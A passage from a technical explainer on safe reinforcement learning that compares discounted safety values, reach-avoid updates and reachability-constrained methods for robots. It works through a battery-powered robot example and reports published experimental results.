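| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps away | 23,025 |

With a 100-step battery and γ_s = 0.99, the Yard has a value of 0.27 just after the robot crosses, so a filter would let it cross. The value turns negative when 68 steps of charge remain, and by then the robot cannot return.

When solved exactly, the discounted method never marks a safe state as unsafe, but it accepts some states from which failure is unavoidable. This is because discounting averages the worst margin so far over random stopping times, and stopping early can only hide a later failure.

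The usual remedy is to raise γ_s towards 1 during training, so that early updates correct large errors quickly and later ones reduce the bias. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a baseline that raises γ_s from 0.9 to 0.99. Even at 0.99, it would still miss anything 69 steps away in the example above. They object that γ_s controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result, so a designer cannot improve one without hurting the other.

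Their alternative uses separate parameters for contraction and accuracy. Any δ below 1 gives a contraction, while accuracy depends on λ. The program looks ahead n steps in a recorded run, where n is random and averages 1/(1−λ), and takes the worst margin over those steps. It includes the current estimate for the last state only with probability δⁿ. With λ and δ both at 0.99 and no cap on n, the certain failure in the example looks safe from 167 steps away instead of 69. Chen and colleagues tested the method on balance and collision avoidance with simulated and real humanoid robots. They report that it found the edge of the safe set and the size of the margin significantly better than the one-step baseline.

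The value they learn is specific to a given policy. It can indicate that a robot is about to fall under its current controller, but a negative value does not show that the robot would also fall under a better one.

#### When the target is something to reach

Hsu and colleagues extended the update to tasks where the agent must reach a target without first entering the failure set. Their discounted solution errs in the opposite direction, because an episode that stops before arrival counts as a failure. If the safety margin is always 1, and the target margin is −1 until the agent arrives k steps later and 1 on arrival, then V_k = 2γ_sᵏ − 1. At γ_s = 0.9, this value is negative for k = 7, so a target seven steps away appears unreachable.

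This is the better error for a return requirement. The robot may wrongly judge that it can't get home when the route is long, and so refuse some harmless trips, but it won't count the Yard as recoverable. Hsu and colleagues prove that every state accepted at any γ_s below 1 is truly successful, and that the accepted set grows towards the true set as γ_s approaches 1.

The proof concerns the exact solution, and neural networks do not inherit it. Hsu and colleagues compared what their networks predicted with what happened when the learned policy ran:

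| Simulated task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car that turns sharply | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Two cars, one defending a target | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In all four tasks, false successes, the more dangerous error, were more frequent than false failures. For the single-car tasks, they stopped relying on the network's number and used only its policy, simulating it from the current state and accepting the state if the simulation succeeded. Given an accurate simulator, this eliminates false successes by construction, and the false-failure rates were 4.8 and 2.5 per cent. Yun and colleagues use the same idea when they check a backup policy by simulation.

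### Discounting the margin and keeping its sign

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discounting in Fisac and colleagues' update ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, start from an existing definition that discounts the margin itself. They develop the theory for reaching a target and note that avoidance is analogous. In discrete steps, the avoidance version is

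V(s) = max over π of the lower limit over t of γ_sᵗ l(s_t)

and the matching update is V(s) = min{ l(s), γ_s maxₐ V(s′) }. ("Lower limit" means the greatest number that the terms never go below.) Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so one failure anywhere ahead makes the value negative. The update is still a contraction, because it multiplies the estimate for the next state by γ_s. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeating it leads to exactly the value in the definition, which is also the solution of the corresponding differential equation.

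The table compares the two kinds of discounting at γ_s = 0.9, with the same margins of 1 and −1 as before.

| Certain failure | Safety value without discounting | Fisac and colleagues | Discounted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step away | −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 7 steps away | −1 | 0.04 | −0.48 |
| 44 steps away | −1 | 0.98 | −0.0097 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new values have the right sign in every row, but the last two are almost the same. Over an unlimited time, the discounted margin of a safe state shrinks towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0, however far it is from the cliff. A filter must therefore treat 0 as safe and any negative value as certain to fail, but a network error of 0.01 makes a failure 44 steps away indistinguishable from no failure. At γ_s = 0.99, the same error has this effect from 459 steps onwards. A finite horizon keeps the values of safe states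 above zero, but they can still be very small. For example, a margin of 1 discounted over 44 steps becomes 0.0097.

In the version about reaching a target, a state from which the target cannot be reached also gets the value 0, so the test for reachability must be "less than 0". El-Hajj and colleagues state the test both as "less than 0" and as "0 or less", but over an unlimited time only "less than 0" works, because no state has a value above 0 and every state would therefore pass the other test.

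Their two experiments do little to test this weakness. In the first, a vehicle can reach the target from everywhere, so there is no boundary to find. In the second, a car has to avoid a round region, and the learned boundary closely matched a reference computed without discounting. Under their listed settings, a car that cannot avoid the region hits it within about a second. The same settings give a margin of no less than −0.025 at the center of the region and discount by a factor of e per second, so a collision three seconds away would have a value between −0.0013 and 0. This would require a very accurate network.

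El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether learning with a network converges. Their proof covers the exact update and its approximation in small time steps, but fitting a network after each update could undo the contraction. Their program used a known model to simulate each action, so the experiments don't show how well the update works for an agent learning from its own steps.

To measure the success of a backup policy, Yun and colleagues define a value that counts safe arrival at the base set once and discounts later arrivals. Discounting shrinks this value but cannot reduce a positive value to zero, so it is positive in the same states with or without discounting. The same is true of the reachability score R.

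### Learning the task under a reachability constraint

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (Yu and others, 2022) puts the safety value into the constrained problem instead of using a filter to correct the task policy from outside. The policy maximizes its task return, subject to the constraint that its worst margin is not negative from any state where lasting safety is possible. This gives each of those states its own constraint, whereas a budget on average discounted cost is one constraint for the whole task. The multiplier is therefore a function μ(s), which a second network learns. A plan to cross the gate after 230 steps would already violate the constraint at the first step.

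Yu and others prove that their method converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, if the learners' step sizes shrink at suitable rates. This result is weaker than a guarantee for a particular trained network, and it doesn't ensure that the agent is safe during learning.

Ganai and others (2023) propose a method called RESPO to handle random environments and bad starting points. It estimates the probability p(s) that the current policy will violate the constraint from state s, and uses this to weigh two aims. Where p is near 0, the agent maximizes reward with a penalty for violations. Where p is near 1, it ignores the reward and tries to return to safety with as little discounted violation as possible. The method is again guaranteed to converge to a local optimum. In the gate example with a battery, a robot that started in the Yard would save its charge if it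 could, instead of working until the battery died.

#### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterward

Reach-avoid methods stop caring about failure once the agent reaches its target. Suppose the robot has to fetch a parcel from the Yard and its battery lasts 100 steps there. Crossing, fetching the parcel and then running flat counts as a success. Sharpless and colleagues instead require the agent to reach the goal and to avoid failure both before and after:

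maximize min{ max over t of r(s_t), min over t of q(s_t) }

Here r is positive at the goal, and q is the safety margin. The best action can depend on whether the agent has already reached the goal, so the method adds the best r and the worst q seen so far to the state.

They prove that the problem can be solved in two steps. The program first computes the safety value V_A for the margin q. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with the reward min{ r(s), V_A(s) }, which is positive only at goal states from which the agent can stay safe. The parcel in the Yard no longer counts as a goal, because V_A is negative there.

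Their second problem, reaching two goals in either order, cannot express "fetch the parcel and come home" when the robot starts at the Dock, because the robot has already visited home and would satisfy it by fetching the parcel and never returning. A designer could use the same method as above, replacing V_A with the value of reaching the Dock, so that the parcel counts only where a way home exists.

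Sharpless and colleagues turned the two problems into a learning algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and an F-16 aircraft, with 1,000 runs per task. The ten baselines included the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues, RESPO, and four methods that use multipliers or similar mixed objectives. The new algorithm came first or second in success rate on every task. Most baselines often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both as the tasks became harder.

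The theorems assume deterministic dynamics. With random outcomes, an average margin can hide a failure. For example, equal chances of a margin of 3 and a margin of −1 average to 1, which looks safe. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for this case, and they tested it by adding noise to a simulated running robot. When the task was to reach a goal and stay safe, their best success rate at low to moderate noise was 8 to 22 per cent above the runner-up's, and at the highest noise every method did badly. When the task was to reach two goals, the lead was over 30 per cent at most noise levels and over 15 per cent at the moderate one. They plotted the maximum over three training runs, so the results show what the algorithm can achieve more than what it usually achieves.

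Pan and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of safe arrival deals with randomness more directly.

### How these methods compare with penalties

Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid update with an ordinary sum of costs on a particle that had to steer around obstacles to a target. The sum included a cost of −1 for reaching the target and a positive penalty for a collision. A penalty of 1 worked reasonably well, although the particle often passed close to obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, learning was much slower than with the reach-avoid update. On a second map with two thin obstacles, the cost-based policies failed in the region below the obstacles, even when a collision ended the episode, while the reach-avoid policy was right almost everywhere.

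The choice of discount factors favors the reach-avoid update in this comparison. The cost-based learner used γ = 0.95, so a target 60 steps away kept only 5 per cent of its weight. The reach-avoid learner used γ = 0.9999, so the same target kept over 99 per cent. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the horizon rather than the form of the objective.

A safety value does not remove tuning altogether either. Suppose the margin is m until a certain failure k steps away, where it becomes −n. Fisac and colleagues' update then gives

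V = m − (m + n)γ_sᵏ

If m is 10 and n is 1, a state just 10 steps from failure looks safe at γ_s = 0.99. To make the 100-step battery look dangerous with m = 1, the designer needs n above 1.73 at γ_s = 0.99, and above 37,000 at γ_s = 0.9. The failure margin acts like a penalty, and discounting inflates the required size of both in the same way. However, the margin has two advantages over a penalty. Its required size doesn't depend on the task reward, and the designer can raise γ_s without changing how heavily the robot discounts the task reward. With El-Hajj and colleagues' update, the sign doesn't depend on m or n, and the difficulty is instead the accuracy of the network.

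An accurate estimate takes many samples, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This is a problem for anyone who wants guarantees during learning when the agent can attempt the task only a limited number of times. Methods that allow for random disturbances also have to learn an extra model or a policy for the disturbance.

The methods differ most when a run starts in a state where failure is unavoidable. An agent with a fixed penalty for failure delays the failure if waiting carries no penalty, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. A single multiplier, μ, works badly in this case. Suppose 10 per cent of training runs start in the Yard with 20 steps of charge, and γ = 0.9. Those runs alone contribute a discounted cost of 0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.012. If the budget is 0.01, no policy can meet it, and μ rises without limit, even for the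 robots that start in the Hall and never cross.

A multiplier for each state limits the problem to the doomed states, although μ(s) still grows there until the designer caps it. A filter based on the undiscounted safety value detects the situation immediately but can't help choose an action, because every action in the Yard leads to the same worst margin of −1. Both kinds of discounted safety value at least favor the action that delays the failure, which leaves time for someone to fetch the robot.
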